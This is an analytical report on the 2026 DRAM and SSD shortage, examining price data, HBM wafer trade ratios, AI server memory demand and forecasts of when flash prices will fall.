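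The average also depends on which products the makers sell. Suppose a maker sells nine gigabits of memory at $1 each and one at $3, for an average of $1.20. If it sells eight at $1 and two at $3 the next quarter, the average rises 17% to $1.40, although neither price has changed.

The real figures don't show clearly which way this effect goes. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year but fell as a share of the total, because revenue from ordinary DDR memory rose 500%. HBM used to be far more expensive per bit, so a smaller share should lower the average. But according to Le Monde Informatique, Counterpoint's MS Hwang thinks HBM prices are only now starting to catch up with ordinary DRAM prices. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that high-capacity modules are taking a growing share of server memory shipments, which could raise the average.

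The average price of all DRAM is a poor substitute for the price of DDR5. Counterpoint's average was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, well below the $3.00 per gigabit that the DDR5 chip cost in September. Long-term agreements that hold down prices for large customers may explain part of the gap.

The makers shipped slightly more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second, so prices rose that quarter because demand grew faster than supply, not because total output fell.

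### Signs of a slower rise

Consumers showed the first clear sign of resistance to rising prices. In July, TrendForce forecast smaller price increases because demand for consumer products was weaker and prices were already very high. *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) reported the same finding and added that long-term agreements were holding down the price of server memory.

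Some memory prices did fall that month. In Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, second-hand 16-gigabyte DDR4 modules were more than 30% below their peak, according to Read (2026), in *Trendforce*, but used DDR4 is a poor guide to the price of new DDR5. South Korean customs data are more relevant. Max, citing the newspaper ChosunBiz, reports that exported DRAM chips were worth $92,183 per kilogram in the first 20 days of August, 8% less than in the same days of July but still five times the level of August 2025. This figure is also an imperfect guide to DDR5 prices because it averages many products.

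By November, forecasters expected prices to level off but not to fall soon. TrendForce predicted increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would raise prices by 8–31% over the year. Pritchard reports that TrendForce expects a decline in 2028.

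TrendForce's forecasts have not been entirely consistent. Twelve days before it presented those figures, it had said price increases should gain momentum in early 2027, according to TechRadar. Peter Shu, chairman of the module maker Transcend, expected prices to level off and saw little chance of a decline.

Companies still wanted memory as price growth slowed. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that PC makers kept buying actively in the fourth quarter, despite weak laptop sales, because they expected supply to remain tight in 2027. Cloud companies seem even more willing to buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), from late August, estimates that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

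Price caps in long-term agreements are another reason to be careful about judging the shortage from prices. 蘇 reports that the caps kept some sellers' server memory prices from rising as fast as the market. Once a customer's price reaches the cap, it stops rising even if that customer still wants more chips than it can get.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported on October 27 that price growth had slowed sharply even though the makers were restricting shipments. Industry sources in the article expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. That forecast can hardly refer to total output, because TrendForce expected DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The sources more likely meant supply to companies like their own.

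### What prices can show about refused orders

A fivefold price increase alongside growing shipments is strong evidence of scarcity. It shows that some buyers were willing to pay far more than before for memory, but not how the makers treated the buyers who went without. A PC company might decide it can't afford a quote of $48 a chip, or it might ask for a quote and get no answer. Neither case ends in a sale, so neither adds a price to TrendForce's survey.

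Contract prices are especially weak evidence during a pause in sales. When Samsung paused sales in October 2025, TrendForce had few new deals to survey. A brief refusal of module makers' orders in August 2026 would hardly show in quarterly revenue, and it might not have moved the published contract price either, because larger customers would have kept paying the prices they had already agreed.

A halt in orders would probably raise the spot price, because buyers without a supplier would turn to the spot market. The 0.33% rise on August 6 does not suggest such a rush, but it covers only one day. Even a sudden jump would not prove a halt, because buyers also hurry to the spot market when they expect prices to rise. Shop prices respond late and unevenly. The 28% jump in the price of the German 64-gigabyte kit could mean that a supplier had stopped delivering or that a shop had sold its older,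 cheaper stock.

Records of quantities are more useful. TrendForce's server memory report for the third quarter describes low fill rates and the lowest stocks of standard DRAM on record. Supplier stocks had already been at historic lows in the second quarter, according to Evertiq. A maker with almost no stock can't accept extra orders for quick delivery at any price. 蘇 reports that the chip makers delivered the agreed volumes to PC companies and module makers quarter by quarter during 2026. This is evidence against a general stop in deliveries, but the chip makers could still have refused to sell beyond existing allocations.

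South Korea's exports of these chips were worth $9.81 billion in the first 20 days of August, about 505% more than a year earlier, while their value per kilogram rose 401%. Dividing the total by the value per kilogram gives about 106 tonnes of chips, compared with roughly 88 tonnes in the same days of 2025. Weight is a crude measure of memory, but South Korean factories were evidently shipping more chips than a year earlier. Many of those chips would have filled orders from earlier months, so there could still have been a short pause in new orders.

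## Enterprise SSD prices and the supply of flash memory

TechSpot's article on halted DDR5 orders also reported rising prices for enterprise SSDs. Their contract prices more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The DRAM shortage was part of the cause, since Samsung and SK hynix made DRAM in factory space that could have produced flash. But by August 2026 flash was easier to get than DDR5, and by November the spot price of flash was falling.

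### Enterprise and consumer prices

TrendForce reported that contract prices for enterprise SSDs rose 48–53% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Enterprise SSD Contract Price 2Q26*, 2026) and 20–25% in the third (*Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26*, 2026). *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) cites industry sources who expected a third-quarter increase of more than 30%. Li's article appeared on July 7, when suppliers were still announcing the prices they wanted. TrendForce published its third-quarter figure three weeks later and noted that buyers had resisted, so its figure is probably closer to what customers paid.

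TrendForce's public forecast for the fourth quarter has no separate percentage for enterprise SSDs. In October, 蘇 reported that TrendForce expected their prices to rise more than in the third quarter, which implies an increase of more than 20–25%. That may be out of date, because TrendForce had cut its forecast price increase for all flash from 15–20% to 8–13% by mid-November, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026).

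The table also includes earlier figures for enterprise drives from TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 4Q25* (2025) and *(Revised) Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26*. The figures for all flash are forecasts. I-Connect007 relayed those for late 2025, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gives those for the third quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Enterprise SSDs | All flash |
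|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | over 20% | 20–25% |
| Q1 2026 | over 70% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 48–53% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | more than in Q3 (October forecast) | 8–13% (November forecast) |

Together, the first four increases raised enterprise SSD prices to at least 3.6 times their starting level. Revenue figures suggest that flash prices in general also rose steeply. The five largest listed makers earned $86.3 billion from flash in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026). That is about five times the $17.1 billion that I-Connect007 gives for the top five a year earlier. Revenue rose more than prices did, however, because makers also shipped more flash and sold more of the expensive enterprise drives.

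Data centers received more drives as prices rose. TrendForce's *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors' Revenue* (2026) reports that the five leading suppliers doubled their enterprise SSD revenue in the second quarter, to $37.6 billion. Prices rose by about 50%, so unless the mix of drives changed a great deal, the suppliers also shipped roughly a third more storage than in the first quarter.

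Prices for consumer drives rose less. Contract prices for the SSDs that PC makers install rose 5–10% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *PC-Client OEM SSD Contract Price 4Q25* (2025), while enterprise drives went up more than 20%. By the second half of 2026, PC makers had large stocks and were fitting smaller drives in mainstream models to save money, so suppliers became more flexible on price.

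*Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that average shop prices for two-terabyte drives rose 137% in the year to September 2026 for the fast NVMe type and 183% for the older SATA type. These increases are only roughly comparable with those for enterprise drives because shop prices include the retailer's costs. The article also gives a 254% rise for a four-terabyte Samsung drive that went from $390 in 2024 to $1,100, but the correct figure is 182%.

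### What AI data centers store on the drives

AI developers need fast storage for training data, because expensive processors sit idle if the data arrives late. They also save the state of the model at regular intervals, so that they lose hours of work instead of weeks if hardware fails. With a common training method, each of these checkpoints stores every model parameter and two further values for it, at four bytes per value, so a checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 12 terabytes.

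蘇 reports that cloud companies now buy drives mostly to run finished models for users rather than to train new ones, and that bit demand for enterprise SSDs should grow more than 80% in 2026. A server has to load a model from storage into memory before running it, and Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD* describes AI operators choosing SSDs over hard drives because SSDs load models faster.

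Many AI services also search a database for relevant passages and add them to the user's question before answering. This is often a vector database, which stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the search can find related text that uses different words. Each question can trigger many small reads, which SSDs handle far better than hard drives because a hard drive has to move an arm to reach data stored in different places.

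Long conversations with AI models can also take up SSD space. As a language model reads text, it calculates intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) and keeps them in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, uses about 330 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The HBM beside an AI processor can hold only a few caches of that size, so an operator may move the cache of an idle conversation to an SSD and read it back when the user returns.

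TrendForce considers the KV cache and document retrieval the main sources of growth in flash sales in the third quarter, IT之家 reported. Software could reduce this demand. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) mentions methods from Nvidia and Google that compress the cache, although operators might respond by keeping more conversations.

Data centers use TLC flash, which stores three bits in each cell, and QLC flash, which stores four. The extra bit makes QLC cheaper per gigabyte but slower to write and quicker to wear out. When American cloud companies raised their orders in September, most of the growth came from QLC drives, according to *机构：受益于北美市场需求持续上调 Enterprise SSD第四季价格预估将持续上行* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

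### Why flash ran short

Flash makers cut production in early 2025, which had tightened supply by the second half of the year, as AI demand was rising. They were slow to reverse the cuts. TrendForce found that they were cautious about spending after years of volatile prices and planned to focus on improving manufacturing processes in 2026 instead of adding capacity.

The two South Korean makers could also earn more by using their factories for DRAM instead of flash. Computer Weekly reported that Samsung would favor DRAM over flash at its Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong sites, which had produced both, and that SK hynix was also replacing flash lines with DRAM lines. In July 2026 TrendForce still described factory space for flash as limited because makers were putting DRAM first. The flash shortage is thus partly a result of the effort to produce more DRAM.

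A shortage of hard drives added to demand for enterprise SSDs. Cloud companies keep rarely used data on large, cheap hard drives, but the manufacturers of these drives had not expanded their production lines and faced long waits for components. TrendForce reported that by October 2025, North American cloud companies were having to buy enterprise SSDs instead. I-Connect007's *Inference AI Driving Structural Shifts in High-Capacity Storage, Nearline SSD Demand Surges* describes flash makers developing large QLC drives to fill the gap.

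Replacing hard drives with SSDs has become very expensive. By July 2026 a gigabyte on a QLC SSD cost about 15 times as much as on a hard drive, and TrendForce regarded the difference as a long-term threat to sales of large SSDs. A company that can wait for hard drives and doesn't need an SSD's speed has little reason to pay that much. The hard-drive shortage therefore probably explains more of the rise in SSD prices in late 2025 than of the increases since.

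For 2026 as a whole, TrendForce estimated that flash supply would fall short of demand by only 4–5%. A shortfall that small could still triple a price because it didn't affect all buyers equally. Servers account for a little over 40% of flash demand. If cloud companies buy everything they want, the 5% shortfall falls entirely on the remaining 60%, and other customers get about 8% less flash than they want. The price then has to rise until enough phone and PC makers sell fewer devices or put less storage in each one.

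### The DRAM inside an SSD

Many SSDs carry their own DRAM chip. The drive's controller can't overwrite old data in flash directly, so it writes the new version to an empty place and erases the old one later. It therefore needs a table showing where each piece of data is, and DRAM is fast enough for constant lookups. A typical table uses four bytes for every four kilobytes of data, or about one gigabyte of DRAM per terabyte of flash. Very large drives can use less DRAM by tracking data in bigger pieces, and some cheap consumer drives have no DRAM chip.

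Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, linked the higher contract price of eight-gigabit DDR4, an older chip, to demand for enterprise drives. One of these chips holds a gigabyte, enough for a one-terabyte drive. TrendForce's research supports the link. In October, 蘇 reported that SSD manufacturers had recently become the main new source of demand for older, low-cost DRAM, particularly because of QLC drives. The large makers were still cutting production of these chips.

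The DRAM shortage also limited the supply of drives. In July, TrendForce found that flash makers lacked enough of their own DRAM for small, high-performance enterprise SSDs, which kept prices rising even as they assigned more flash to data centers.

A drive's DRAM chip is now a considerable part of its cost. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that an eight-gigabit DDR4 chip averaged $42.71 on the spot market on November 27. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) gives a November price of $24.90 for one terabit of flash. A one-terabyte drive needs eight terabits, or about $199 worth, so at these prices its single DRAM chip would account for 18% of the combined cost of flash and DRAM.

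Samsung benefits because it makes both DRAM and flash memory. I-Connect007's *Global Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors Post Over 50% QoQ Revenue Growth* reports that many customers worried about DRAM turned to Samsung for SSDs in late 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung took 38% of the top five suppliers' enterprise SSD revenue. Kioxia and SanDisk have no DRAM factories and must buy DRAM from other companies.

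Demand for these DRAM chips explains little of the DDR5 shortage, because the reports are about DDR4. Competition for factory space probably matters more, and DDR5 buyers gained from it at the expense of flash buyers.

### Flash supply for 2027

In early August, industry sources reportedly told DigiTimes that some flash capacity for 2027 was still open, although makers had already allocated much of their DRAM. Other evidence suggests that flash was less scarce than DRAM. On July 29, TrendForce reported that enterprise SSD suppliers were filling a larger share of orders and receiving fewer urgent ones. Fill rates for server DRAM, by contrast, were low that quarter. According to Burke and colleagues, SanDisk had committed half of its 2027 output and 67% of its 2028 output to long-term agreements.

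On December 2, IT之家 reported TrendForce's finding that long-term agreements covered half of the 2027 flash supply. The other half may not all be available, because makers also sell through shorter contracts. In October, 蘇 wrote that customers had already claimed most of the additional enterprise SSD output.

But demand for the remaining supply has weakened. Evertiq reports that Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for enterprise SSDs by more than American companies increased theirs. The Chinese companies lacked AI processors, had large stocks of drives and were competing fiercely on the price of AI services. In DRAM, by contrast, North American buyers took the server memory that Chinese companies gave up, according to 권. Flash for 2027 is therefore likely to be easier to buy than DDR5.

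### The forecast of high prices until 2030

In August, TechRadar's *SSD price pain predicted to last until 2030* reported a storage executive's forecast that SSD prices would stay high for several more years. The market has since weakened. On November 5, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers believed flash prices could not rise any further after about 18 months of increases. Two weeks later, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and that prices for every flash product would be falling from the second quarter. TechSpot dates the start of the decline to the second quarter, but Evertiq and 권 both give the first.

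Spot prices were already falling, and TechSpot reported a drop of about 20% in two weeks. Supply is also growing. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects makers to raise their spending on flash production by 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion, and to produce 25–30% more bits. The Chinese maker YMTC, which ranked third by shipments in the second quarter, has become more willing to negotiate on price.

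Still, prices can be high even after a long decline. TrendForce expects flash revenue to grow 29% in 2027, according to 권. If makers sell 25–30% more bits, that forecast implies an average price about the same as in 2026. Even after a 19% drop, the November price of $24.90 per terabit was about five times the $4.80 that Computer Weekly gives for summer 2025, though the two prices may cover different types of flash.

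To return to their 2025 level from 3.6 times that level, enterprise SSD prices would have to fall by about 72%. If they fell 10% a quarter from early 2027, this would take about three years, until roughly the beginning of 2030. At 20% a quarter, it would take less than a year and a half. The executive's date is therefore believable if "high" means above the 2025 level, but the evidence since November is against a flash shortage lasting that long.

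The pace is uncertain that far ahead. In July TrendForce expected supply to ease only in the second half of 2027, but within four months it was forecasting the first price declines for the start of that year. It now says the depth of the downturn depends on how quickly Chinese cloud companies use up their stocks, whether China changes its restrictions on buying foreign AI processors, and whether large American data centers planned for 2028 win approval.

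## How AI servers take capacity from ordinary DDR5

AI data centers leave less DDR5 for other buyers in three ways. Memory makers produce HBM on wafers they could have used for DDR5, server companies outbid PC companies for the DDR5 that remains, and the newest AI servers need large amounts of low-power DRAM from the same factories. HBM was always only part of the explanation, though many accounts blame it alone. It explained less in the summer of 2026, when ordinary DDR5 was so profitable that Samsung and SK hynix reportedly began giving it more capacity.

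### Why HBM uses so much silicon

HBM and DDR5 share factory capacity, so each extra wafer used for HBM leaves one fewer for DDR5, phone memory or other products until the maker installs more machines.

The makers chose HBM when AI spending took off because it brought in more revenue and profit per wafer, according to Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. AI developers pay for its speed. A single stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, delivers 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of data per second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes for a DDR5 module.

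This speed requires larger chips. DRAM chips store data in banks, blocks that can work on separate requests at the same time. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks and a DDR5 chip has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a report on a conference talk by Micron chip designer Raghu Sreeramaneni. Running so many banks in parallel takes extra area for data paths, power delivery and the vertical wires that connect the layers of the stack. The extra area adds little storage. Each layer of Micron's 36-gigabyte, 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 3 gigabytes, compared with 2 for a common DDR5 chip.

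Stacking also wastes some chips. Suppose each layer has a 99% chance of surviving assembly and one bad layer ruins the stack. Then about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work, compared with about 85% of 16-layer stacks. Micron is already sending samples of 16-layer stacks to customers.

A logic chip under the memory layers passes data to and from the processor and adds no storage. Micron makes this chip itself, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), so the chip takes up some of its factory capacity. *How AI Broke the Memory Market* (Fleischer, 2026) reports that Samsung was turning to its 4-nanometer logic process for HBM4. A logic chip made on a separate production line uses no DRAM wafers, so this layer probably affects DDR5 supply less than the size of the memory chips does.

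HBM is also slow to make. Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products, said in *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026) that each generation is more complex to make and takes longer.

### The trade ratio

The trade ratio combines these effects: it is the wafer area a bit of HBM takes divided by the area a bit of DDR5 takes. In December 2025 Micron put the ratio at three to one and expected it to rise with each new generation of HBM. In May 2026 the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said it was "more than three times", according to *Micron*, a preview of the company's results (Otto, 2026).

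Sreeramaneni gave the latest figure, again roughly three, in a talk on August 23, 2026. But it compares DDR5 with HBM3E, the older generation of HBM. When asked whether newer products were narrowing the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better" and that Micron could close it only by giving up performance.

The ratio for HBM4 is therefore probably above three, although Micron gave no number. That ratio matters more now because the market was due to move from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of 2026, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race* (Wang, 2026). Micron has an interest in persuading investors that memory will stay scarce, but TrendForce independently arrived at a ratio of about three to one in 2025.

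If a maker moves 10 of its 60 DDR5 wafers to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 16.7%. If a DDR5 wafer holds three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, the 10 HBM wafers hold only as much memory as 3.3 DDR5 wafers, so the maker's total output falls by the equivalent of 6.7 DDR5 wafers. The loss would be larger with HBM4, which has a higher ratio.

If the maker has promised a customer a fixed amount of HBM, a higher ratio changes the 16.7%, because the maker has to move more wafers to produce that amount. If it moves the same 10 wafers, the figure stays at 16.7%. The fixed amount is the more realistic case, since by December 2025 Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. The table shows both cases. Its two higher ratios are assumptions, because Micron has said only that the ratio is rising.

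| Trade ratio | Bits from 10 HBM wafers, in DDR5 wafers | Wafers needed for the same HBM order | Fall in DDR5 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Micron's latest figure) | 3.3 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 3.5 (assumed) | 2.9 | 11.7 | 19.4% |
| 4 (assumed) | 2.5 | 13.3 | 22.2% |

### Servers and PCs compete for the same chips

After allocating wafers to HBM, a memory maker still has to divide its DDR5 chips between RDIMMs and PC modules. When server companies order more RDIMMs, PC makers get fewer chips even if HBM production stays the same.

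Server demand grew faster than Micron had expected. In March 2026, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) forecast that the number of servers sold would rise by a low-teens percentage that year. By June, Micron had raised its forecast to the high teens. It expected mid-teens growth for ordinary servers and faster growth for servers with AI processors.

AI creates some of the demand for ordinary servers. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, runs its language model on an AI processor but often runs code and searches databases on general-purpose processors (CPUs). The data center then needs more racks of CPUs, which need their own memory. Vaidyanathan told Cutress that companies had long invested too little in this supporting equipment and then suddenly had to catch up.

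Some of the demand for memory had little to do with AI. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* found that memory makers shifted toward HBM just as companies were replacing old servers and PCs, and while phones were selling better than expected. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that "the industry was caught off-guard."

Cloud companies can usually outbid PC makers because they lose more by going without memory. An AI server that lacks a few RDIMMs may leave expensive processors idle. A PC maker has to recover the higher cost of memory from each laptop's buyer. In February, HP told investors that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building its PCs, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier, according to Tom's Hardware.

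TrendForce expects the largest cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It estimates that memory will take up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If these figures are right, the companies will spend about 2.2 times as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and 9% less on everything else, including buildings and processors. That cut seems unlikely during a construction boom, so the 68% may be too high.

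Even server companies can't get all the memory they want. In June, Micron said the server forecast was higher partly because customers were putting less memory in each server than the company had expected, so they could build more servers from a limited allocation.

Micron's shipments are the most direct evidence that memory moved away from PCs. Between December 2025 and February 2026, its core data center unit shipped more bits than in the previous quarter, while its mobile and client unit, which supplies phones and PCs, shipped fewer. In the quarter that ended around the start of September, mobile and client was the only unit to ship less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

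These figures cover August, but they include phone memory and flash as well as DDR5. Some customers may have bought less because of the price, so the decline doesn't prove that Micron refused orders.

### Phone memory in AI servers

AI servers now also use low-power DRAM (LPDDR), the memory in phones and thin laptops, to save electricity. Micron says its low-power server modules use one third as much power as DDR modules, which leaves more of a data center's limited power supply for processors.

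Low-power memory capacity per CPU is growing fast. In December 2025, Micron was sending customers samples of a 192-gigabyte low-power module. By March 2026 it had a 256-gigabyte version, which allows two terabytes per CPU, four times as much as a year earlier. AI agents could increase demand further. Otto reports that Nvidia has introduced Vera, a CPU designed specifically for agent workloads, and Vera uses low-power DRAM.

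Server demand for low-power DRAM affects DDR5 indirectly. The two are different chips, but makers can build either on the same wafers. A maker that needs more low-power DRAM for servers has to take chips from its phone customers or wafers from another product, which could be DDR5.

However, a CPU with low-power memory doesn't need RDIMMs, so some of this demand replaces demand for DDR5. If an AI server would otherwise have used the same amount of DDR5, the switch mostly moves the shortage from servers and PCs to phones. It worsens the DDR5 shortage only if the new servers hold more memory than the old design would have, or if the low-power chips take up more wafer area per bit.

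Both may be true, since capacity per CPU has quadrupled and Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026) reports that Micron's managers partly attributed rising costs to higher trade ratios in both HBM and low-power DRAM. Futurum wrote the article partly with AI and gives no ratio for low-power DRAM, so this is weaker evidence than Micron's direct statements about HBM. According to the article, making these chips reliable enough for data centers is still a challenge, which could slow their adoption.

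### The memory in one AI server

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that works as one very large server, with 72 AI processors and 36 CPUs. Each AI processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, equal to eight of Micron's 36-gigabyte stacks. Each CPU can have eight low-power memory modules. With 192-gigabyte modules, that is about 1.5 terabytes per CPU and 55 terabytes for the rack, consistent with Micron's figure of over 50 terabytes.

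The table compares the rack with a PC with 32 gigabytes of DDR5. The last column counts each bit of HBM as three bits of DDR5 and assumes that low-power DRAM uses the same wafer area per bit as DDR5.

| Type of memory | Amount in the rack | Equivalent 32 GB PCs, by capacity | Equivalent 32 GB PCs, by wafer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 20.7 TB | 648 | 1,944 |
| Low-power DRAM | 55.3 TB | 1,728 | 1,728 |
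| Total | 76.0 TB | 2,376 | 3,672 |

One rack therefore takes up about as much wafer area as the memory in 3,700 PCs with 32 gigabytes each. Micron says the average PC has half that much memory, so the rack equals more than 7,300 average PCs. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation uses the HBM3E trade ratio for HBM4.

Low-power DRAM makes up almost three quarters of the rack's memory and nearly half of the wafer area, so HBM is only part of the rack's demand. The rack's processors use no DDR5 as main memory, so a PC maker would not see Nvidia bidding for the same chips. The rack reduces DDR5 supply by using wafers that could otherwise go to DDR5.

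Other AI systems use DDR5 directly. Micron says Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack for running trained AI models, has up to 12 terabytes of it, enough for 375 PCs with 32 gigabytes each. AI servers with Intel or AMD processors normally use RDIMMs too.

### Data centers' share of DRAM

In March 2026, Micron predicted that data centers would for the first time account for more than half of the industry's DRAM demand that year, and more than half of its flash demand, measured in bits. The forecasts include ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and Micron did not explain its method.

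Fleischer, writing for the electronics design company Altium, gives a higher share. He reports that "some analysts" expect data centers to use up to 70% of all high-end memory chips made in 2026, but he doesn't name the analysts, describe their method or say which chips are high-end. The figure is a share of high-end chips, not of total output. If that category includes all HBM and leaves out cheaper PC and phone memory, 70% is compatible with a share of just over half of all DRAM.

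Micron's forecasts also show how little of the recent growth went to other customers. Micron estimated that DRAM demand grew by a little over 20% in 2025, and it expected shipments to grow by a similar or slightly larger amount in 2026. The industry would then ship about 150 bits in 2026 for every 100 in 2024. If data centers take half, they get 75 bits, which Micron expects to be more than double what they got in 2024. That means they got fewer than 37.5 bits in 2024 and everyone else got more than 62.5. Other customers would also get 75 bits in 2026, an increase of less than 20% over two years.

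PC and phone makers as a group may therefore have received slightly more memory in 2026 than in 2024. They ran short either because they wanted more than that small increase or because some of them got much less than others.

HBM's share of the wafers is harder to establish. In late 2025, OpenAI signed initial agreements with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate data centers, which would need up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. According to Reuters, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent company, said this was about double the world's monthly HBM production. That would put HBM production at roughly 450,000 wafers a month.

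Assuming the world's DRAM factories were processing about two million wafers a month, HBM took between a fifth and a quarter of them. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, it supplied only about 9% of the bits. Counting bits therefore understates how much capacity data centers use. With half of all bits, including all the HBM, they would use nearly 60% of the wafers. These estimates are rough because they rely on a year-old round number from an executive.

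### The shift back toward ordinary DRAM

HBM earns more per wafer than DDR5 only if its price per bit, as a multiple of the DDR5 price, is higher than the trade ratio. Tom's Hardware reported in August that HBM sold for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. At a trade ratio of three, an HBM wafer would bring in 67% more revenue than a DDR5 wafer. If the HBM price stayed the same, a 67% rise in the DDR5 price would be enough to make revenue per wafer equal.

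Contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose another 58–63% in the second, according to the same article, so they roughly tripled in half a year. HBM prices could not rise as quickly because makers such as Micron had agreed on them for the whole year. The five-to-one price ratio therefore probably dates from before the surge. If HBM had stayed at its old price, it would have cost only about 1.6 times as much per bit as DDR5 by the summer, and a wafer of HBM would have brought in roughly half as much as a wafer of DDR5. The real gap was probably smaller, since HBM4 is newer and more expensive and many DDR5 customers had contracts that held their prices down.

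Micron's results fit this timing. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, the gross margin of its cloud unit, which includes HBM, was 66%, compared with 54% for the mobile and client unit. One quarter later, mobile and client was ahead, at 79% to 74%. By the summer, the mobile and client unit's operating margin was 88%, compared with 76% for the cloud unit. Margins measure profit per dollar of sales, not per wafer, but the shift in favor of mobile and client is clear.

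SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, had the most to gain from changing course. Han (2026), in *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share*, reported in August that the company's focus on HBM had slowed the growth of its ordinary DRAM business, so it benefited less from rising prices than Samsung and Micron did. Its long-term contracts, which TrendForce blamed for its slow price growth, may also have limited the benefit.

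On June 24, *I'm painfully aware that the RAM crisis looks dire of late* (Allan, 2026) described SK hynix as set to focus more on consumer RAM than on AI. A month later, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) described a more limited change, in which Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly assigning additional or flexible capacity to "server DDR5 and other conventional memory products" while still making all the HBM they had promised customers.

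The difference matters to PC buyers because not all ordinary DRAM is consumer RAM. If the makers put the extra DDR5 chips on RDIMMs, data centers get them. Wang's version also fits Micron's shipments that summer better, since they fell only in the phone and PC unit, which had the highest margin. That margin evidently wasn't enough to win the unit more supply, perhaps because Micron had already committed volume to larger customers.

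The change could not have relieved the shortage in August, because a DRAM wafer typically spends about three months in the factory. Wafers that a maker switched to DDR5 in late June would have become finished chips in the autumn. But the reports of the change make a general halt in DDR5 sales less likely. A maker that was giving more capacity to DDR5 in July had little reason to stop selling it in August, although it may have had no chips to spare for small customers.

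### How much of the shortage HBM explains

A common claim is that HBM caused the shortage. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, says in its summary that AI-driven demand for HBM is "creating shortages across industries."

HBM made the shortage worse. If it took 22.5% of the wafers, as the estimate from Chey's remark suggests, using all of those wafers for ordinary DRAM would have raised ordinary DRAM output by about 29%, more than a normal year's growth. This is an upper limit because AI processors would still have needed some other kind of memory.

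The timing doesn't support HBM as the only cause. Makers began giving HBM more capacity after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two years later DRAM was still plentiful, and suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock, according to TrendForce figures that Reuters cites. By October 2025 they held only two to four weeks' worth. Server demand rose sharply that year. Micron had expected server unit sales to grow 10% in 2025, but by December it forecast growth in the high teens.

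Slow supply growth also contributed. Micron cites several constraints, including a lack of clean-room space, long construction times, and HBM's growing volume and trade ratio. It adds that moving to a finer manufacturing process now increases bits per wafer by less than it used to. Earlier cuts in factory investment had left the makers with little room to expand.

HBM had used up the industry's spare capacity, but by the summer of 2026 server companies' demand for ordinary DRAM was contributing more to the DDR5 shortage. The strongest evidence that HBM was not the only cause is that the shortage did not ease once the makers preferred to build DDR5. Contract prices kept rising through the third quarter, mainly because of additional RDIMM orders.

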